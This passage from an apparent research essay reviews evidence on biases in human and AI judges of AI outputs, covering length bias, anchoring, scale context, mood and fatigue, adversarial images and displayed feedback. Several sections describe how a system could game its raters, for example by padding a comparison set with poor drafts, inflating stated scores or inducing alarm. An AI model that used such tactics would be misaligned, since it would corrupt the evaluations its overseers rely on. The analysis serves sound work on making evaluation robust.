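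Choices can also suggest a difference where there is hardly any. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers repeatedly. The average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models usually picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of their choices went against their own majority verdict for the pair. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency is concentrated in close pairs, which matter least for ranking models. This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for detecting exploits, because a small bias matters most in close pairs.

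### Human experts

People may not respond to these rewrites as AI judges do. The best recent evidence on human raters comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers judged legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write at three levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two documents, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against a detailed checklist, the higher-level one scored better 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing took less than half as long as scoring.

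But the better document was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Let Q be the advantage, in percentage points, that an excellent document has apart from its length, and L the advantage of being longer. If rewriting changed only which document was longer, then

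50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. On that assumption, about two thirds of the excellent documents' original lead was associated with length. Some of this may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more of the issues. The lawyers did not score the lengthened documents against the checklist, so the experiment doesn't establish whether choosing favours length more than scoring does.

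People also give longer answers higher scores. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a one-standard-deviation increase in answer length was associated with 5.6 more rating points, compared with 1.9 for lists and headings. Participants also picked a preferred answer in each conversation, so their scores may differ from those they would have given each answer alone.

Experts tend to agree more when they choose between two items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.80 when the rankings came from choices and 0.70 when they came from scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that the choices were more accurate, because experts can share a bias, and the result may not apply to chatbot answers. Zhao and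 colleagues still kept the scores, because a choice between two paintings cannot show whether both are good or both are poor. They used the choices to rank the paintings, then used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to place that ranking on a scale from 1 to 5.

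## Anchoring and scale context in numeric ratings

Developers often ask raters to score an answer numerically to find out whether it is good enough to use, but the score can change even when the answer does not. In anchoring, a person's judgment moves towards a number they have just considered, such as a score displayed beside the answer. Scale context means the scale's labels and the other items a person has rated, which affect the number they choose for a given impression. Anchoring and scale context can have opposite effects. For example, a displayed 9 out of 10 tends to raise a mediocre answer's score, while an excellent answer in the same batch tends to lower it.

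### The wheel of fortune and later evidence

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them to say whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it showed, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

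People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

The Many Labs project found larger effects than the earlier anchoring experiment it repeated. High and low anchors moved estimates of quantities such as the population of Chicago by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 originally. But as *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out, the project changed the procedure. Experimenters told participants whether the quantity was above or below the anchor instead of asking them. Someone who is told that a city has more than a certain number of people has learned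 something about its population and should use it in their estimate.

The evidence for anchoring is weaker when the number is arbitrary. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an overall effect of 0.83 standard deviations, but reduced or no effects when the anchor was random, referred to a different quantity from the one being judged, or was seen only incidentally. *Anchoring in economics* pooled 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for things and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported. When 316 people generated a price with a ten-sided die and then valued a bottle of wine, the price made no detectable difference to their valuations.

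Random anchors shift numeric estimates in some settings. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had 512 people in Prague spin a simulated slot machine to get a number from 1 to 1,000, then say whether an object such as the Eiffel Tower was larger or smaller than that many metres. When they later estimated the objects' sizes, their estimates were about 234 metres higher on average with an anchor of 1,000 than with an anchor of 1.

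### Three explanations

The insufficient-adjustment account holds that people start at the anchor, move towards a plausible value and stop as soon as they reach one. If so, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of half or twice the true length. Their estimates after high and low hints differed by 1,567 km, and a time limit did not significantly widen the gap. The limit halved the time people took, but they did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens the test. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another version of the account, in which people stop early because a large adjustment feels extreme.

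According to the selective-accessibility account, asking whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 800 metres brings to mind facts that suggest great height, and the person then bases the estimate on those facts. Bahník's results fit this account, but Röseler and colleagues consider it refuted by other experiments.

In a third account, scale distortion, the anchor changes how people use the scale. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems short, so they choose a larger number for the same mental picture of the tower. Any later number on the scale should then replace the anchor's influence. Bahník's participants made all 13 comparisons before any of the estimates, which put twelve other questions between each anchor and its estimate. The anchors still affected the estimates, and the anchor from the previous comparison had no detectable effect. Scale distortion is therefore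 unlikely to be the main cause, unless people remembered each anchor and thought of it again when estimating.

The explanation matters because it determines whether a displayed score also affects later choices between the rated answer and others. It will if the score changes what the rater believes about the answer, but not if it changes only how the rater uses numbers.

### Range-frequency theory

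The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory describes how the other items in a set affect a rating. It combines two habits. People match the lowest and highest items they have seen to the ends of the scale, and they try to use each part of the scale about equally often. Let s be an item's subjective value, and let r be its rank among N items, counting from the lowest. The range value and the rank value are

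R = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) and F = (r − 1) / (N − 1),

and the judgment is

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

The weight w is about 0.5 in experiments, according to *Theories of Contextual Judgement*. Suppose two raters each score a set of five AI answers from 1 to 7, so the score is 1 + 6J. Both sets include the same answer, which has a quality of 60.

| Quality of the five answers | Range value of the 60 | Rank value of the 60 | Judgment | Score |
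|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 55, 58, 60, 100 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.475 | 3.85 |
| 20, 60, 90, 95, 100 | 40/80 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |

Each rater puts all five answers in the right order, since both R and F rise with quality. Pooling the two raters' scores, however, can rank a worse answer above a better one. If the answer of quality 60 in the second set had quality 65 instead, it would score 3.44, still below the 3.85 that the first rater gave a worse answer.

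Context also changes the gaps between scores, which affects any test that subtracts one score from another. Suppose an extra argument raises an answer's quality from 58 to 60. If the other answers have qualities of 50, 55, 59 and 100, the answer overtakes one of them and its score rises by 0.87. If they have qualities of 20, 90, 95 and 100, its score rises by less than 0.08. The argument has lost most of its effect by the invariance criterion, although raters value it equally in both cases and only the other answers differ. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) warn of the same problem in psychology experiments, where researchers read such differences as evidence of how people combine information. The two could create and reverse these patterns by changing which items people judged.

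Not every experiment has found an effect of rank. In response to one critical study, *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that the study's design could not have detected such an effect reliably, and that research on related judgments provides strong evidence for it.

### Sequence and the start of a session

The formula assumes a fixed set of answers, but raters see them one at a time. With a single answer, both R and F are zero divided by zero, so the theory gives no score for the first answer of a session. With two, it gives one the lowest possible score and the other the highest. Raters presumably compare early answers with ones they remember from elsewhere, so early scores depend on each person's past experience. A few practice answers that span the range would give everyone a similar starting point.

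Earlier items can also affect a rating. When people learn to label tones or lines with numbers, their responses lean towards the previous item and away from those before it. Raters of chatbot answers might do the same, but the effect could be much smaller because a written answer has more to judge than a tone's loudness.

### Displayed scores, confidence and labels

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect of an AI system's number on people with expertise. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with the system's estimate in view. The weight they gave the advice was

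(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate),

and it averaged 0.51. A participant who began at 40% and saw the system's 60% would typically finish near 50%.

Moving toward the system's number is not obviously a mistake. If a person and a system are equally accurate and err independently, the best way to combine their estimates is to average them. Participants moved toward the system's number whether it would have improved their estimates or worsened them, but they could not always have known which. If raters gave the same weight to the self-assessment of a system trained to win high scores, however, every ten points of inflation would raise its score by about five.

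AI judges vary in how closely they follow players' claims about their chances of success. In the wargames of *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a player states the odds that a move will succeed and an AI judge decides how difficult the move is. If the judge merely repeated the player's odds, the correlation between stated odds and difficulty would be −1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was −0.93 under a partly rule-bound method and −0.31 when it judged freely, while a panel of four judges using a third method had a correlation of +0.09. Some negative correlation is reasonable because players may know their chances, but Gemini followed their claims much less closely when it judged freely.

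An earlier score often comes with other information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) separates the effects of some of this information by comparing three requests to a judge: one with no history, one saying that the text is a revision, and one that also gives a previous score below 4 out of 5. Comparing the second and third requests still does not isolate the effect of the score, because the third also includes the attempt number.

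A label can shift people's ratings even if it contains no number. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), evaluations of commenters averaged 3.91 when a label attributed the comment to a human, 3.15 when the label attributed it to an AI, and 3.11 when there was no label.

The range of response options also affects answers. Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked people how much television they watched each day. Some chose from options running from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others from options that began at "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. The Many Labs project repeated this with about 5,900 people and found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to the share of people giving an answer rising from 39% to 61%. People seem to treat the middle of the scale as normal. A rater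 unsure how serious an error is may likewise take the options as a guide to what the designer expects.

Stated confidence also depends on whether people are asked for a value or for the odds on a given value. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the truth, for 24 quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. They gave the typical answers to a second group and asked for the odds that each exceeded the truth. If the two groups had agreed, the second would have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events to which it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, since events to which it gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time.

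### Presentation sensitivity in AI judges

In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) varied the scale and the displayed feedback but not the judged texts. They tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, AI models that return a choice or a score without an explanation. Each model scored 1,500 edited headlines for humour, 1,500 chatbot responses for helpfulness and 1,500 summaries for relevance. The table gives the average change in score as a percentage of the scale's length, for the three models in that order.

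| Task | Favourable instead of unfavourable reader feedback | Three levels instead of the original four or five | Seven levels instead of the original four or five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | +4.0, +7.3, +21.2 | −2.8, −3.5, −6.8 | −7.6, −5.2, −3.7 |
| Helpfulness | +16.5, +3.4, +10.3 | +2.2, +4.7, +0.8 | +1.4, −1.7, +0.8 |
| Relevance | +5.7, +3.0, +6.9 | +5.9, +7.9, +1.1 | +2.6, −0.7, +0.7 |

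Changing the format affected the order of the texts less than it affected their scores. Rank correlations with the original format ranged from 0.90 to 0.996, and Clef Flash's relevance scores were the least stable. A careful reader would also make some of these shifts. The top label for humour changed from "Funny" to "Very funny" or "Extremely funny", and a headline may be funny without fitting either of the stronger labels.

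Agrawal and Mamidi found that made-up favourable feedback raised scores for every model and task. This feedback was no evidence that a joke was funny, though the opinion of most real readers would have been. When the models chose between two texts, the instructions told them to judge only the text, yet switching which one "80% of previous readers preferred" changed Perplexity Decider's choice in 40% of humour pairs. Repeating an identical request changed it in 0.08%, so a developer who checked only whether the model gave the same answer each time would have missed the problem.

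When Agrawal and Mamidi asked Clef Flash which of two responses was less helpful, in 68% of pairs it picked the one it had already called more helpful.

### When a shifted score matters

Whether a shift in scores counts as exploitation depends on whether developers use the scores themselves or only the order of several answers to one prompt. Adding half a point to every score changes the verdict in the first case. In the second it changes nothing, because the order and the gap r_A − r_B in the Bradley-Terry formula stay the same.

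Safety thresholds apply to the score itself. Suppose the numbers in the range-frequency example measure danger instead of quality, and a company blocks any answer that scores 3.5 or more. It would block the 60 in the first session and release it in the second, although both raters ranked every answer correctly. A rater who has spent the morning on very dangerous answers may score a moderately dangerous one too low to be blocked. The scores themselves also matter when developers compare this month's model with last month's, or one team's raters with another's.

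If a score shifts because the designer changed the rubric, the system has not exploited the judge. But a system can exploit scale context if it controls what appears beside its output. Suppose it adds three poor drafts, of quality 25, 28 and 30, to the second set. The answer of quality 60 moves from second-lowest of five to fifth-lowest of eight, and its score rises from 3.25 to 4.21. The original five answers stay in the same order, so a check of their ranking would not detect the manipulation.

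### Possible remedies

The simplest defence against a displayed number is to collect the rater's own score first. Warnings look less promising, since FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replication attempts, lists a failed attempt to confirm that forewarning changes how far people adjust from anchors they produce themselves. Developers also can't easily select resistant raters. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures do not reliably identify who is susceptible.

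Best-worst choices avoid the numeric scale by having a rater pick the best and worst of four answers, which settles five of the six possible pairs. Röseler and colleagues offer a little support for such formats, since anchoring disappeared when people only had to say whether a grid contained more of one letter than another. But counting letters is not much like judging an essay, and in Agrawal and Mamidi's study, endorsements changed choices as well as scores. Best-worst choices also can't show that all four answers are unsafe.

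Rescaling within a rater means subtracting that person's average score, and often dividing by the spread of their scores. This corrects for generous and severe raters if each one sees many randomly assigned answers. It can make comparisons worse when the sets of answers are small or unequal. In the range-frequency example, the first rater's scores average 3.38 and the second's 4.49. After subtraction, the 60 is at +0.47 for the first rater and −1.24 for the second, which widens the gap from 0.60 to 1.71. The gap widens because the second rater's average was higher due to better answers, not generosity, and subtracting it removed that real difference in quality.

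Reference items are answers that every rater scores along with the new ones. Using them only to fix the ends of the range can widen the gap between the scores that the same answer gets in different sets. If both sets gain a terrible answer of quality 0, the range value of the answer of quality 60 becomes 0.6 in each, but its scores become 5.2 and 4.0, twice as far apart as before. The two distortions had partly cancelled each other, and the reference item removed only one of them. With 20 shared references spread from 0 to 100, the gap falls to 0.25, but raters must score four references for every new answer.

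A method that takes less work is to place each new answer between the references that the same rater scored just above and just below it. This works even if the rater stretches parts of the scale, as long as the rater keeps the answers in order, and it lets developers set a threshold at a particular reference answer instead of a number. Someone still has to decide how good the references are, and that judgment can depend on whom developers ask. In Agrawal and Mamidi's experiment, Jev's relevance scores for summaries had a correlation of 0.60 with experts' ratings and 0.06 with crowd workers' ratings.

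## Mood, fatigue and time pressure in the evaluator

A rater can score the same answer differently on two days. An incidental state is a mood, tiredness or time pressure with a cause unrelated to what the rater is judging, such as a bad night's sleep or a train to catch. Alarm that the answer itself provokes is not incidental, since it may be a fair response to the answer's content.

Psychologists have several accounts of how mood, fatigue and time pressure might change a verdict. People may treat their mood as information about what they are judging, so someone who is gloomy because of the rain may attribute the gloom to the report they are reading and conclude that it is poor. Tired people may make less effort and choose the easiest or safest answer. People in a hurry may rely on quick cues, such as length, headings and a confident tone, because they have no time to check the reasoning.

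Most of the research measures whether an evaluator's state shifts the verdict, not whether it changes the force of an argument. A state can shift the verdict without changing the argument's force, as with the tired evaluator of the bridge report, so even a well-established effect of mood or fatigue would be weaker evidence of exploitation than it first seems.

### Mood as information

The best-known evidence on mood comes from *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In one of its two experiments, a research assistant telephoned 84 people and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The calls took place either on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell or on two rainy days. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the caller started by either saying nothing about the weather, mentioning it in passing, or saying it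 was of interest to the study. People reported being more satisfied on sunny days, but only when the caller had not drawn their attention to the weather.

The remark about the weather tests how mood affects judgment. If people treat their mood as evidence about their lives, they should discount it when it has an obvious outside cause. If a bad mood instead affects judgment by bringing sad memories to mind, a reminder that it is raining should make less difference. In the other experiment, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their own lives in vivid detail. Schwarz and Clore (2003) later explained that this task deliberately favoured the memory theory, because the students had just been thinking about relevant events. Yet the effect of a bad mood disappeared when students could blame it on something unrelated to their lives. The effect of a good mood remained, perhaps because people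 seldom look for the cause of a good mood.

Large surveys have not found the effect of weather on reported life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found essentially no effect, according to Data Colada. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) used answers from more than a million Americans and found that most weather conditions had no relation to life satisfaction, and that the few exceptions were tiny.

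These surveys covered ordinary days, whereas the 1983 callers chose days when the weather should have affected mood unusually strongly. But the 1983 experiment had only about 14 people in each of its six conditions. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which is larger than most effects in this kind of research. The evidence does not support a weather effect on everyday judgment, and there is very little evidence for one on unusual days.

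The theory that people use mood as information could still be right. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, a study in which people repeatedly reported their feelings in daily life, found that satisfaction was related to how they felt at the time. The study could not rule out other explanations, such as a common cause of both.

### Disgust and moral judgment

Disgust once looked like a stronger example. In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Schnall, Haidt and colleagues exposed people to a bad smell, put them in a filthy room, had them recall a disgusting experience or showed them a disgusting film clip. Disgust could make moral judgments harsher in all four experiments, though in three of them the effect depended on how sensitive participants were to their own bodily sensations.

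Landy and Goodwin (2015) then pooled 50 published and unpublished studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and it fell to −0.01 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was largest when experimenters used tastes and smells to induce disgust, so these methods remained the most likely to show that disgust amplifies moral judgment.

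In a 2011 experiment, 57 people drank something bitter, something sweet or water before judging six stories about wrongdoing, and those given the bitter drink judged more harshly. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi et al., 2020) combined 11 repetitions by a group of laboratories, with 1,137 participants in total, and found little or no support for the effect. Disgust unrelated to the act being judged may change moral judgments slightly in some circumstances, but these results do not support a general effect.

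Evidence from real courts also needs checking. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which judges ruled more harshly on hot days and after their college football team had lost. In 2022, the legal scholar Holger Spamann re-examined the study of hot days and traced its result to coding errors, data errors and case selection. Using data from 1990 to 2019, Spamann ruled out an effect of the size first reported.

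### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the most famous study of tired judgment. It examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on parole requests. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of requests that the judges granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

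Danziger and colleagues suggest that judges who have made many decisions choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Granting a request seemed to take more work. It took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for a refusal, and the written ruling was nearly twice as long. Almost half of the refusals only postponed the case, so some judges may have been putting off hard decisions.

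This explanation requires that weaker cases did not tend to come later. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges chose when to take a break without knowing which case was next. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings and replied that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. But *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they did not say whether it was still as large.

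Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern. The simulated judge received cases in random order, granted 36% of them, worked for up to an hour at a time and did not start any case that would run past the limit. Because granted cases take longer, few of them fit into the end of a session. With five minutes left, 12% of the cases that deserved a favourable ruling would still fit, compared with 46% of the others. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit would therefore be

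0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

Any case that did not fit into one session opened the next, which raised that session's success rate. In the simulation, the rate fell from about 45% to almost zero.

Such a judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues say real judges did not have. Glöckner therefore ran a version without this foresight. The rate still fell by about 15 percentage points, because he followed the original study in dropping the last 5% of cases and assumed a slight correlation between successive rulings. Neither version explains why real judges granted so many requests at the start of the day, and Glöckner concludes only that the original study overestimated the effect of fatigue.

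New data from the same parole system support a smaller decline. Meier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, collected 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and included the cases at the end of each session. The share of requests granted fell from about 60% to about 30%. Differences in legal representation did not explain the fall, and tests of Glöckner's predictions found little evidence that time management was the main cause.

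But the two papers describe the order of cases differently. The 2011 paper says it almost always depended on when lawyers arrived. The 2025 paper cites officials who said the prison service set it at random, although delayed vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. A decline within sessions has survived at about half its original size, in one parole system. Its cause remains uncertain because a break provides food and rest and may improve a judge's mood, and some unrecorded difference between early and late cases could still contribute.

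### Depleted effort

The theory behind the parole study is ego depletion, the idea that self-control and decision-making draw on a limited mental resource. It has found little support in large laboratory experiments, where a short tiring task had almost no effect on the next task. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Vohs and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.06 in a study by 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants.

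A day's work may be more tiring than a laboratory task, so *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. For each call, the nurse rated on a five-point scale how urgently the patient needed to see someone. The researchers fixed their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give more urgent ratings, which are the safe choice, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

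The main comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and calls from the same pool of patients go to nurses on either shift almost at random. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken about four. The morning nurses' ratings were only 0.07 points higher, or 0.05 standard deviations. A second comparison, of calls before and after breaks, found small differences that went against both predictions. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

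A researcher could easily mistake a daily pattern in the same records for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m. and 19.3% around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because different patients call at different times, partly due to clinic hours. Much of the earlier evidence for fatigue in medicine consists of such daily patterns. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, published in 2026, still cites the parole study and a rise in antibiotic prescriptions late in doctors' shifts as support for decision fatigue.

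This test counts against decision fatigue as a strong and general effect, but weaker or more specific effects could exist. The nurses used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, and most raters of AI answers have nothing similar. The researchers also inferred fatigue from hours worked without asking the nurses how tired they were. They measured whether ratings leaned in a predicted direction, not whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have made more errors that cancelled out on average.

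### Images seen in a flash

Experiments on brief viewing come closer to testing the criterion because they compare manipulated images with unmanipulated ones. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They showed the images to 38 people. Each image appeared for about 63 or 71 milliseconds before being covered with visual noise, and participants were asked which of two things it was.

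An alteration could cause mistakes simply by making an image less clear. The researchers therefore compared each altered image with a control that had the same alteration turned upside down, which made the alteration almost harmless to classifiers. People made more mistakes with the altered images than with the controls. Several of the same researchers later put the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

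In another condition, the alterations could push people towards a particular answer. Participants might see an aeroplane altered so that the classifiers would label it a dog, and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the intended animal more than half the time. The bias was significant among quick responses but not among slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the alterations fooled people in a hurry but generally not people with unlimited time. This looks like a good example of the criterion, since the manipulation works mainly when the viewer is rushed.

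The 2023 research complicates the example. When 50 people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, they got 13.5% of the altered images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Some of the effect therefore remained without time pressure, although Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the alterations may have hidden parts of the animals that people needed to see.

The main experiments gave people unlimited time and used much subtler alterations. In one, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Both stayed on the screen while participants decided which looked more like a cat. The weakest alteration changed the brightness of each pixel by no more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People still chose the version that the classifiers favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for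 guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

This exploit works even when people have unlimited time, but it is very weak. It sways a choice that has no right answer, and people made relatively few mistakes when they had to say what an altered image showed. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, nevertheless presents it in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* as a reason to worry about AI systems that manipulate people with great precision. A bias of two percentage points matters little to one person, but it could matter to a company or campaign that shows an image to millions.

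Earlier studies disagreed about whether people and classifiers respond similarly to such images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often anticipate how a machine would label images that fool it, including patterns that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled which images and possible answers they used. Many of those images were obviously strange, whereas the 2023 alterations were easy to dismiss as noise.

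The effect on images has the best experimental support of those described so far, but it concerns perception, not the weighing of reasons. Giving people more time has not reliably helped with text or numbers. Order effects did not shrink when Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers wait and reflect, and a time limit did not significantly strengthen anchoring in the experiment on the lengths of rivers.

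### Why a sound argument can fail on a tired reader

If fatigue does change the force of arguments, it would weaken many good ones, because following a long argument takes effort. Suppose an evaluator scores, from 0 to 100, how strongly a document supports a conclusion, once after a good night's sleep and once at the end of a night shift. The table shows how many points each addition to the document is worth in each state.

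| What the writer adds | Force when rested | Force when tired |
|---|---|---|
| A short, clear reason | 20 | 20 |
| A sound proof in twelve steps | 30 | 5 |
| A confident summary with no new reason | 1 | 15 |
| A twelve-step proof with a well-hidden error | 30 | 5 |

The original criterion marks everything except the short reason as suspect. It is wrong about the sound proof, which became less persuasive only because the tired evaluator could not follow it. If developers used this test to filter training data, they would teach a model to avoid any argument that takes concentration to follow.

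Some evidence suggests that distraction has opposite effects on good and bad arguments. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to strong or weak arguments about tuition fees while keeping track of flashes on a screen. Greater distraction made the strong arguments less persuasive and the weak ones more persuasive. The direction in which an argument's persuasiveness changes with the listener's state therefore matters more than whether it changes.

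A verdict may also change with the evaluator's state because the case was close. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* treats it as a sign of weak preferences about the legal merits when irrelevant factors strongly influence a judge. An evaluator who finds two answers almost equally good may choose one before lunch and the other after it, even if neither contains a trick.

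### Choosing a reference state

One repair is to choose a reference state, s*, in which the evaluator is rested and unhurried, and to count only force that vanishes there. An argument a is then suspect in an everyday state s if

F(a; c, p, s) > 0 but F(a; c, p, s*) ≈ 0.

In the table, this rule flags the confident summary but not the sound proof. It requires four verdicts for each argument, one with the argument and one without it in each state, so developers would probably apply the rule only to a sample of verdicts.

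Elsayed and colleagues used essentially this rule when they took the true content of an image to be what an unhurried viewer sees in it. They acknowledged that researchers who wanted to fool people with unlimited time would need "a better ground truth signal" than human labels. The rule cannot detect an exploit that works on the reference evaluator, as the subtlest image alterations did. It also accepts the proof with the hidden error, because that proof persuades only people alert enough to follow it.

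The reference state determines what counts as an exploit, so it matters who chooses it. Developers have an interest in the choice because quick verdicts are cheaper, and a developer who tried several states could report the one in which its model did best. Fixing the state before anyone collects verdicts would prevent this selective reporting, but the chosen state could still be a poor one.

Evaluators could compare the verdicts they gave when rested and when tired and say which they stand by, much as people sleep on an important decision. But their choice may depend on their state when they make it, since a tired evaluator might regard the rested verdict as naive. Asking them only when they are rested assumes that rested judgment is better, which is what the comparison was supposed to test.

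A less biased method is to test evaluators in different states on questions with known answers, then use the state in which they are most accurate. This follows Irving and Askell's advice to test a filter where the truth is known. The best state could differ between tasks. Rest and time should help someone check a proof, but they may not help someone judge whether a joke is funny or whether a message would comfort a grieving friend. Developers must then assume that the state that is most accurate on the test questions is also best for questions whose answers nobody knows.

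The parole judges show how hard it can be to choose which state of the evaluator to use as the reference, even when later outcomes are available. Most people would choose the judge who has just had a break. Meier and colleagues, who checked which prisoners later returned to prison, provide some independent support for this. Using the order of cases as a source of chance variation, they estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's probability of parole lowers the probability of return by 0.6 percentage points. If so, the refusals late in a session led to more crime.

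That estimate depends on the disputed assumption that the order was arbitrary. If riskier prisoners tended to appear later, they would be refused more often and reoffend more often even if fatigue had no effect. Israeli law also requires judges to weigh the severity of the offence as well as the risk of reoffending. Someone who gives severity more weight could accept the estimate and still prefer the stricter rulings from the end of the session.

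## AI outputs that change the evaluator's state

An answer that opens by praising the user's question may put the user in a good mood before they score it. This mood is an induced state, meaning a state of the evaluator caused by the output being judged. An induced state comes only with the output that benefits from it, whereas tiredness after a bad night affects how a rater judges everything they read that day.

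### Why varying the starting mood misses the effect

A test of mood puts evaluators in different moods before they read and then compares their verdicts. This assumes the moods last until they judge. Suppose a report recommends that a hospital replace its software, and the last paragraph repeats an earlier warning about hackers in capital letters without adding a reason. One evaluator starts out calm and another anxious. The capitals leave both very alarmed, and each raises their score for the recommendation from 55 to 80. The paragraph has a force of 25 whatever the starting mood, so it passes this part of the invariance criterion. Choosing a rested and unhurried reference state doesn't help, because the capitals alarm a rested reader too.

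Let s be the evaluator's state before reading an addition a, and t the state it leaves them in. The total change in the verdict has two parts:

v(c + a, p, t) − v(c, p, s) = [v(c + a, p, t) − v(c + a, p, s)] + [v(c + a, p, s) − v(c, p, s)].

The first bracket is the effect of the change in the evaluator's state. The second is the effect the addition would have if the evaluator stayed in state s. For the paragraph in capitals, the two parts might be 24 and 1. But both brackets contain v(c + a, p, s), the verdict of someone who has read the paragraph without reacting to it, and nobody can observe that directly.

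### Urgency

Someone who thinks an opportunity is about to disappear has a reason to decide without checking further, so they may rely on quick cues, as any hurried rater might. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats urgency as a scarcity of time and notes that other kinds of scarcity also create urgency, as when people panic-bought toilet rolls during the COVID-19 pandemic.

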